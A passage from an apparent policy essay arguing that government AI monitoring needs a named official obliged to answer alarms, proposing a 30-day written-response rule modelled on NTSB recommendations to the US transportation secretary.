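A working monitoring system requires someone with authority to be obliged to act on its data. In 2019, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to find ways to collect better data on automation and AI. According to Rep. Walberg's office, the resulting report found that policymakers lacked the data they needed, and there is still no consistent or timely way to measure how employers use AI. The UK's institute is explicitly "not a policy-setting body", and the process in the Senate bill ends with a published report that nobody is required to respond to.

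Aviation offers a better model. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't regulate airlines. When it sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for rejecting any of it.

A similar rule for AI could name a minister or regulator for each indicator and set a shorter deadline, perhaps 30 days after an alarm. That official could respond with a new safety rule, a request for a company's data, or an explanation of why the alarm was probably false. Requiring a response instead of a particular action would leave room for judgment, which matters because even a strict threshold produces some false alarms.
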